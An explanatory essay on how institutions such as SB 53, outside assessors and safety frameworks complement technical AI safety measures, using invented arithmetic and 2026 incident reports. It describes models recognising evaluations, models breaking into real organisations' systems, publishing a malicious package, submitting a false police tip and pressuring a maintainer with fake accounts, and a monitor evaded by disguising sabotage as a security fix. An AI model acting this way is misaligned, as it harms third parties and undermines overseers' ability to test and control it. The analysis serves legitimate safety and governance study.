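# Institutional complements to technical safety measures in frontier AI development

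## Technical and institutional safety measures, and when one complements the other

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of them. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Developers respond with technical safety measures, which are things they do to a model or its software to reduce risk. Laws, regulators, company policies and outside assessors determine who sees the results of that work and what has to happen next. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about how much of this institutional structure the technical work needs. Much of the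 disagreement is about whether particular measures strengthen each other or only duplicate each other.

### Where the frontier lies

There is no agreed definition of "frontier" AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of developers, includes AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, also defines the frontier by capability. It sets no threshold for model size or training computation, because the boundary moves as the technology does.

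Legislators usually want a definition that a company can check in advance. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a figure that includes any later rounds of training and that a developer can estimate before starting. In December 2026, backslashN (2026) drew attention in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, to Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including later training. Models below the threshold fall outside the California definition however capable they are, so the duty to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model does not cover them. The legislature anticipated that the definition might become outdated, and it required a state department to recommend by January 2027,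 and every year after that, whether to update it. For comparing safety measures, it is better to define frontier models by capability, since a filter or a test serves the same purpose whether or not a model exceeds the compute threshold.

### Five technical measures

Safety training changes the model itself. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rated well. For example, the model learns to decline requests for instructions to build a bomb from household materials. It may still comply when the wording is unfamiliar. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers getting past refusals by translating the request into Swahili or putting it in the past tense. Attackers find other workarounds after developers fix the known ones.

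Tests measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a capability test in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the help raises the success rate. A behaviour test might ask a "red team", people who play the attacker, to try to talk the model into giving bomb-making instructions, which it should refuse to give. Both kinds of test can miss problems. A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access, and models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

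Usage filters are programs, separate from the model, that scan its inputs and outputs. If safety training fails and the model drafts a recipe for a nerve agent, an output filter can block the draft before the user sees it. Filters require extra computation, and some attacks get past them too.

Containment limits what a model can access. A developer might run a coding agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) on a machine with no internet connection, so that it cannot post anything online even if it tries. But the agent also cannot book a flight or update a website, and much of the commercial demand is for agents that can do such things.

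Monitoring means watching a model in use and stepping in when something looks wrong. For example, a user might ask in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires to touch together. Each question is harmless on its own, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has no reason to block either. Someone reviewing the whole account might notice the connection, although misuse split up like this remains hard to detect.

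None of the five is reliable alone. By developers' own figures, skilled attackers with ten tries could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The usual response is "defence in depth", which means stacking several imperfect layers so that one catches what another lets through. This depends on the layers failing for different reasons, which matters a good deal in the arithmetic below.

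### Institutional measures, and two things called a sandbox

An institutional measure is a rule, body or procedure that specifies who must know about, decide, check or answer for something. California law has examples of each. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards different capabilities require. The framework must describe how they review their test results before deciding to release a model. They must also explain how they use third parties to check the risks. A company that makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk breaks the law and can face civil penalties.

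Institutions in this sense can be private as well as public. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk staff's. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would verify safety practices and report incidents. An internal rule that one named executive must approve every release would also count. Most real frameworks combine technical and institutional measures, and SB 53 defines a framework as "technical and organizational protocols".

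The word "sandbox" often causes confusion because programmers and lawyers use it differently. Programmers mean an isolated computer system in which they can run untrusted software without risk to anything outside. Containment often relies on such a system. Lawyers mean a time-limited scheme in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed or explained. It is clearer to call the programmers' version a "test environment" and keep "sandbox" for the regulatory scheme.

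In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe building a platform on which Finnish companies and universities could experiment with AI together. Their software controls who may enter, routes requests through approval steps and logs what everyone does. They concluded that these features do not make the platform a regulatory sandbox under the European Union's AI Act, because that also requires a supervising authority, a formally agreed plan and someone accountable for the outcome, which software cannot supply. A company can also take part in a regulatory sandbox without using an isolated machine, while real customers use its product.

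### Complements, substitutes and preconditions

Two measures are complements if having one makes the other more effective at reducing risk. They are substitutes if they serve the same function, so having one makes the other less valuable. A precondition is stronger than a complement, because without it the other measure achieves nothing.

An invented example shows how a complement works. All the numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and no measured rates stand behind them. Suppose a firm tests every new model for some dangerous ability. The test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and when it does, the firm acts on the finding (by holding the model back or fixing it) 60% of the time. A dangerous model stays off the market only if both things happen, so

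share of dangerous models released = 1 − (catch rate × follow-through).

With these figures, the firm stops 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of dangerous models and releases the other 52%. The firm could raise either rate, or both, to 95%.

| Share of dangerous models released | Firm acts on 60% of findings | Firm acts on 95% of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Test catches 80% | 52% | 24% |
| Test catches 95% | 43% | 10% |

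The better test produces 15 more findings per hundred dangerous models, but a finding helps only if somebody acts on it. The test therefore improves the outcome by 9 percentage points in the left-hand column, where 60% of findings are acted on, and by just over 14 in the right-hand column, where 95% are. Firmer action also helps more with the better test, improving the outcome by 33 points rather than 28. Making both changes improves it by about 5 points more than the sum of the gains from making each change alone, which makes them complements.

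In this example, acting on findings more reliably helps more than improving the test, but only because follow-through was weaker to begin with. If the test were poor and the firm scrupulous, improving the test would help more. In general, follow-through limits what better testing can achieve. A firm that acts on 60% of findings will release 40% of its dangerous models even if its test is perfect, and further research on testing cannot lower that share.

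Nobody can put a percentage on how often firms follow through, but there is reason to think it is below 100%. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and note that a firm which delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The example also treats the two rates as unrelated, which is probably too optimistic. If a firm finds it hardest to hold back its most commercially promising models, and those are also the most capable, follow-through will be weakest for the models that most need it.

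Two safety measures are substitutes when having one reduces the benefit of improving the other. Suppose a firm runs two independent tests, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models, and always acts on the results. Both tests miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of dangerous models. Improving one test to 95% lowers that to 1%, a drop of 3 percentage points. If the firm used only that test, the same improvement would lower the share missed from 20% to 5%, a drop of 15 points. The improvement helps less when there are two tests because the second already catches 80% of the additional models that the improved test would catch.

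A measure that substitutes for another can still be worth adding. The second test cut the misses from 20% to 4%, and defence in depth consists mostly of substitutes in this sense. But the tenth layer is worth much less than the second. The 4% figure also depends on the tests being independent. Suppose instead that 10 in every 100 dangerous models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave well in any test. Each test still misses 20 in 100 overall, but both now miss the same 10, plus about one more by coincidence, so the firm releases about 11% of its dangerous models rather than 4%.

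Institutional measures can substitute for technical ones as well as complement them. An outside assessor who reruns the developer's own tests in effect provides a second test, which adds little if the first was good and the developer was honest about the result. If the same assessor can delay a release, or just publish the finding, the developer is likely to act on test results more often, which makes every test more valuable. The value of outside assessment therefore depends on whether it changes how often problems are found or how often the developer acts on them.

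Preconditions are the case where one of the rates is zero. A regulator that has full power to order dangerous models off the market but cannot tell which models are dangerous stops none of them. Some countries may be drifting towards that position. Qiao and colleagues examined the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, and in verifying that companies comply. Weaker capacity is still above zero, and a country can use test results from elsewhere, but more legal authority achieves little where detection is poor. Technical measures can also depend on institutional ones. Outside testers with excellent methods cannot assess a model without access to it and the records behind it, which a law or a contract has to grant.

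### How an institution can weaken a technical measure

The discussion so far assumes that the institution does not make the test worse, but a rule or an inspection can raise one of the two rates while lowering the other.

It can do so through false assurance, where a certificate or a published policy makes people more confident than the evidence warrants. In the example above, a better test reduced releases from 52% to 43%. If the certificate that came with the new test made managers slightly more relaxed, so that they acted on 50% of findings instead of 60%, releases would rise to 52.5%, slightly above the rate before the test was improved.

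Published safety frameworks leave developers room to choose their safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades such documents, gave one framework 50% for how precisely it defined the safeguards on released models. The framework's appendix listed "potential safeguards" for models with high capability, with a warning that the list was not a definitive account of what the company would apply. The framework did commit the company to having sufficient safeguards before release, but it left the company to judge what was sufficient.

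Outside assessments can be hard for the public to check. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, a respectable one, was that the material could speed up other AI developers. The redactions prevent the public from tracing how METR reached its conclusions. However, METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings relied on them. This reduces the risk of false reassurance, because careful readers can tell how much they must take on trust.

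Visible procedure seems to reassure people. Waseem and colleagues observed that people in their Finnish project cared more about audit trails and transparent approvals than about what the AI could do when judging whether the platform was ready. This was an impression from a small project, and they did not measure it. If it holds more widely, a company could gain a good deal of trust from its record-keeping alone.

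An official test creates a different problem because it gives developers a reason to train for that test. China is the clearest example, though its exam mainly covers political content, not weapons or loss of control. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of a Chinese standard from 2024, has sections on a bank of test questions and a bank of questions that a model should refuse. Before public launch, a model must now handle a 2,000-question exam and refuse at least 95% of the prompts meant to draw out subversive answers. Specialised agencies have emerged to coach companies through the exam, according to telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story.

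Coaching of this kind need not be cheating, and some of it may well make a model behave as the authorities want in ordinary use, but nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it does. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* makes the related point that China's pre-launch assessments assume a model will behave in public as it did in the test, which fails if the model can tell the two apart. Models can learn to do that with no regulator involved, but the official exam adds a commercial reward for doing well on one known set of questions. In the example, suppose a law makes the firm act on 95% of findings but coaching lowers the test's true catch rate from 80% to 60%. Releases fall from 52% to 43%, whereas without coaching the law would have cut them to 24%. About two-thirds of the law's benefit is lost, even though the official scores would improve.

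Developers can also find ways around rules based on a single number. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on loss alone would leave a developer free to use the second stage to gain the capability it gave up in the first.

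The last worry, and the most familiar from other industries, is that people who could be testing models write reports about testing them. SB 53 requires a large developer to keep up a framework that covers ten subjects and review it yearly, publish a report with every new or substantially changed frontier model, and, as a rule, send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months. The drafters tried to limit the burden by letting developers put the required information in the model documentation they already publish, and by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

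The Finnish platform is a small example of how institutional measures can take priority over technical ones. Its builders implemented roles, approval steps and audit logs with some care. However, the main software had no comprehensive automated tests, and the only test file for the component that anonymises sensitive data was a default placeholder that did not test the anonymisation. The builders were open about this and had chosen it deliberately for a prototype. A frontier developer has far more staff and may be able to do both the paperwork and the testing. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements will affect practice or actual risk. Paperwork could plausibly displace testing, but the extent will remain unknown until someone measures the hours spent on each.

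## Whether technical measures are enough without outside institutions

People who want laws, regulators or assessors around frontier developers tend to rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Tests and other technical measures cannot establish by themselves that a model is safe.
2. Some safety failures lie in the developer's organisation.
3. Developers have reasons to release early, and people outside the company bear part of the harm if something goes wrong.
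4. Outside institutions can correct this.

A reader can accept some of these points and still reject the conclusion. A security engineer may agree that today's tests are poor but conclude that companies should build better ones. An economist may agree that companies release models too early but doubt that an official would pick a better date. The argument became easier to check in 2026, when several developers discovered that models being tested had got into other organisations' real computer systems.

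### Tests cannot establish safety alone

A safety test samples only part of a model's behaviour. Its results can mislead because real use includes situations nobody thought to test, or because the model detects the test and behaves differently.

AI models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the institute's findings. OpenAI also reports that its newer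 models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looked at what Anthropic had published on this point. Anthropic had examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and scored how far awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. It found a connection in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour, which readers would need to judge how far to discount the audit.

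Test awareness weakens good results more than bad ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10 in every 100 models have a dangerous tendency, and a test passes every safe model and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. Then 92 models pass, of which 2 (about 2%) are dangerous. If test awareness halves the catch rate to 40%, 96 models pass, of which 6 (about 6%) are dangerous. A pass is now weaker evidence of safety, but a fail is as informative as before because only dangerous models fail in either case.

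AISI's researchers give testers similar advice about real models, which do not divide so neatly into safe and dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

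Safety audits can also miss dangerous behaviour in situations they don't test. In 2026, four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September of that year, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its staff had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. When they later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It is uncertain how well these figures predict behaviour in real use, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

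A sceptic can reply that tests aren't expected to prove safety, and that defence in depth is meant to catch what they miss. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Anthropic found that its newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

This is a fair reply, but the other layers also have problems. A different set of Anthropic's monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying of the incidents. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless someone intervened. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many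 of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Technical measures reduce uncertainty about a model, but a person still has to judge what remains uncertain. This does not imply that the person should work outside the company.

### The setting of use matters as well as the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took the point about tests further in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that a model's safety can't be judged without specifying who is using it, for what, and with what protections around it. For example, a persuasive email can have the same wording whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so the model drafting it can't distinguish the two. The malicious part is the link or attachment, which may never be included in the model's input. Email providers and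 web browsers are in a better position to catch it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no amount of testing the model in isolation could settle whether it is safe, so their view supports the premise about tests. It fits the rest of the argument less well, because most proposals for frontier AI institutions concentrate on the developer and the model, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to come from the people who run email services, software repositories and other likely targets.

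The events of 2026 partly support them. One of the Claude models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour, before anyone at Anthropic knew it was there. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. Nobody had asked the model to attack those systems. Unlike the email example, in which a bad user makes an innocent-looking request, this case involved a legitimate request that the model chose harmful means to carry out. As models act more on their own, their own tendencies matter more in every setting.

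### Some failures lie in the organisation

In these cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, built the ones that went wrong. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the case with the most serious effects, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

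How the incidents were discovered is more revealing than the mistake itself. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of 141,006 of its test runs. On 24 July it found three incidents, the earliest from April, and on 27 July it notified the affected organisations. It managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

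The earlier search had missed some records. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while compiling files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it blamed mainly faulty operations, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued the task recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own account.

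A second batch of disclosures followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe behaviour, some of it on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but one of them still upset people. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip, written as if by a witness.

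Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The list was meant to prevent harm but missed an ordinary case of it. The site marked the false tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic's own account gives the date as 8 October. The police did not know about the tip until then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable".

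| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | What led to the discovery | When those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during cybersecurity tests | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | From 27 July |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | Collecting files for METR | By 9 September |
| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | An internal review | 7 or 8 October |

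The earliest of the first three break-ins went undiscovered for about three months, the fourth for about seven months, and the tip for ten weeks. All four break-ins happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Its safety test records therefore contained evidence of a safety problem, but nobody looked at the relevant part for months.

The table exists because Anthropic searched its records and published the results. A company that never searched its records would have no problems to report, so the table does not show that Anthropic is worse run than its competitors.

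The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguably an engineering problem. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, regards them as failures of containment, in which the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees in part, since it believes proper isolation would have prevented the four break-ins. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the changes that followed, including closer monitoring and more secure test environments. On this view, developers need to do the technical work properly, and outsiders have little to add.

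Engineers have known for decades how to disconnect a computer from the internet. What was missing was a procedure to confirm that somebody had done it, and a person responsible for reading the logs. One of Anthropic's own remedies is an institutional measure it adopted for itself, a set of requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The incidents make a strong case for such measures but, by themselves, a weaker one for outside bodies, since Anthropic wrote the rules without being told to. However, Anthropic found the four break-ins only after another company's announcement and an outside evaluator's need for files had led people to look, which strengthens the case for outside bodies.

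### Developers gain from early release, and outsiders bear part of the harm

The economic premise is about what a developer leaves out of its calculations. A company that releases a model a month early gains a month's revenue and perhaps a lead over its rivals. If the model then causes an accident, the company pays for part of the damage and other people pay for the rest. The company comes out ahead on average whenever

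gain to the company > share of harm it pays × added chance of an accident × size of the harm.

Say the month is worth $50 million to the company, and releasing early adds a 2% chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million. A company that would have to pay a fifth of it faces an expected cost of $40 million, so it releases. It would do the same at any share below a quarter. (These are invented figures. Nobody knows the real ones, and the developers probably do not either.)

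Early release can still be the right decision, because users also gain from having the model sooner, and the company leaves most of that gain out of its decision too. If the extra month is worth $100 million to users, the total benefit, including the company's $50 million, is $150 million. That is less than the $200 million of expected damage, so the company should have waited. If the month is worth $160 million to users, the total benefit is $210 million and the early release was right, even though strangers bear most of the risk. A company that had to pay for all the damage would wait in both cases, because it would compare the $200 million with only its own $50 million. The premise therefore shows that a company's decision can differ from the best one for everybody, but not that every company releases too early.

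There is less direct evidence of haste than theoretical argument for it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. A developer can therefore skip a voluntary outside test, though commercial pressure may not have been the reason in this case. Anthropic has also called for a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", which makes more sense if a company expects to lose by slowing down alone. By contrast, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's own safety tests.

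Defenders of the present arrangements point out that companies already face consequences for their mistakes. Victims can sue, and customers and staff can leave. If liability made the company in the example pay more than a quarter of the damage, the company would hold the model back even without a regulator. Reputation clearly has some effect too. Newspapers around the world reported the Philadelphia police's complaint, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring.

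Both kinds of discipline depend on outsiders finding out. Two of the companies whose systems Claude entered had not noticed, and a company cannot sue over a break-in it does not know about. The police did not know about the tip. Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026, and Bot Mutiny relays a report that Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. Worse, reputation can punish the wrong behaviour, because a developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds gets bad headlines it might have avoided by not looking.

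Liability also deters too little when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. If a release carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected damage is $100 million. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million, and it would still go ahead for a gain of $50 million. Disasters of this size are the hardest harms to leave to the courts, and they are also what worries people most about frontier AI. The courts may do well enough with smaller harms, where the victim knows what happened and can trace it to the company.

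### Outside institutions can correct this

This premise holds only if an outside body can see what the company sees, understand it at least as well, and change what the company does. The 2026 evidence is mixed on each of these abilities.

The strongest argument for outside institutions is that they help uncover problems. METR's agreement to investigate the four break-ins gives it wide access to records and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Its involvement helped even before it examined anything, because staff discovered the fourth break-in while preparing to hand over files. Outsiders can also compare models across companies. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results when they tried their experiments on models from other providers, so the problem was not limited to one developer's training. After the October disclosures, Conrad Stosz, a former head of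 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called for "independent, credible, third-party verification" of AI systems. Stosz now works for Transluce, an AI oversight lab, so he has a professional interest in the issue.

The most awkward evidence for the premise comes from AISI itself. In July 2026 the institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking ability and had deliberately given it internet access, as was standard practice there at the time. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond its task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

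AISI, a public body with no commercial motive, had thus made a mistake much like the developers'. Its independence did not prevent ordinary testing errors. It handled the aftermath well, publishing a report in August and pausing its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, and it could resume most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

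Involving outsiders can also create new risks. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in test environments that an outside partner had built, and a misunderstanding between the two organisations caused them. Each additional assessor or agency that handles a powerful model adds another set of machines to secure and another chance for each side to misunderstand what the other has done.

Regulators also usually know less about a model than the people who built it, and the builders can be wrong. Anthropic had all the records and its own specialists, and it still gave a misleading diagnosis in July. An official who had only the July report would have had good reason to attribute the incidents to faulty equipment. The European Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI, which the press reported in October, also came after the companies' own disclosures. Access can partly close this knowledge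 gap, as METR's agreement is meant to do. Expertise is harder to arrange, although AISI has shown that a government can employ people who can investigate a frontier model themselves.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that an early rule may make a bad practice hard to change. If a legislature had copied AISI, the best-regarded government tester, in June 2026, it would have required every developer to test hacking ability with live internet access, for the sake of realism. By October AISI had abandoned that as its standard practice, but developers would still have been legally bound to follow it. A rule requiring companies to monitor their models' written reasoning would run a similar risk, given AISI's findings about the weakening of monitoring. AISI could change course within about two months because no law required it to keep its practice.

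This objection applies most strongly to rules that prescribe a technique. A duty to tell affected people promptly, or to let an assessor see the logs, would have been as sensible in October as in June. But a duty to report would have done little to shorten the longest delays of 2026 if the deadline was counted only from when the company discovered the problem, because Anthropic cannot report an incident it has not found.

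### How far the argument reaches

The premise about organisations is the best supported, because it rests on dated events that the companies and AISI have themselves described. The premise about tests also holds if it claims only that a good result leaves real doubt. The economic premise is convincing for harms that victims cannot see or that exceed what a company could pay, but disputable for other harms. The claim that outside institutions can fix these problems is the weakest of the four. Outsiders demonstrably caused developers to find problems in 2026, but the incidents include no example of an outsider getting a developer to make a better release decision.

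That establishes a general need for institutions, because the people affected could not see what had happened, the company had not looked, and somebody outside it needs a dependable way to find out. A contracted assessor, a regulator with inspection powers, a law requiring companies to search their records, or an insurer that insists on seeing those records before offering cover could each provide one, and the four premises do not show which would be best.

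The dates suggest starting with earlier detection, because Anthropic's long delays came before discovery. Once it knew about the first three break-ins, it told Irregular and began contacting the victims within three days, and the police heard about the tip within ten. In cases like these, a body that made companies look sooner would have achieved more than one that could give them orders. Decisions about release may be different. A company that is quick to stop an internal test, at little cost, may still be slow to hold back a finished model because doing so can cost it a great deal.

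## How a test result becomes a decision: thresholds, safety cases and outside assessors

A developer cannot decide whether to release a model from a test score alone. Someone first has to decide which score would be worrying, then whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that reaches it, and finally whether the company should delay the release. Developers settle some of these questions in advance in safety frameworks, usually by making conditional promises. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon until it has stronger filters. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold.

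The developer controls nearly every step from testing to release. Its staff choose and run the tests, compare the results with a threshold the company wrote, and argue that the safeguards are sufficient. Its executives pick the reviewers and decide whether to release the model. California law now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents, but readers of those documents mostly learn what the company concluded.

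### From a measurement to a threshold

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI development, which would leave developers less time to find the faults in each new model. An outside assessor saw the figures behind Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's own research, and published a partial disagreement with the estimate.

Measuring how fast models are improving leaves a lot of room for judgment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including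 other developers' models gave 1.4. If only the developer sees the analysis, it can publish the most convenient defensible estimate without writing anything false.

Results also depend on the "harness", the software that turns a model into an agent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) relays a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A test with a poor harness can therefore put a model below a threshold that it would cross with a better one.

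Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

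When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the framework needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 2, the best estimate is 1.97, and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). There is then about a 46% chance that the true value exceeds 2. If the company had promised to act whenever that chance was above 10%, it would have to act on any estimate above about 1.6. It would miss fewer models that had crossed the threshold, but it would also take precautions with many that had not.

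In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. The disagreement over the threshold matters because a company that places a model just below it can put off any precautions that crossing it would trigger.

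### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent work on its own research software. An invented and much shortened case might contain:

- Claim: the agent can do this work without a serious risk of secretly sabotaging it.
- Argument: the agent is unlikely to try, and if it did, a monitor would catch the change before it took effect.
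- Evidence: the agent sabotaged nothing in tests that gave it the chance. When a red team hid sabotage in 200 code changes, the monitor caught 190.
- Counter-evidence: the agent could often tell that it was in a test. All ten changes that the monitor missed used the same trick, which was to present the sabotage as an approved security fix.

A catch rate of 95% would be fairly reassuring if the misses were random, but here an agent that discovered the trick could probably use it repeatedly. The company could repair the monitor and repeat the trial, or narrow the claim by requiring a person to approve every security fix. If the company left out the counter-evidence, a reviewer would see only the 95% catch rate.

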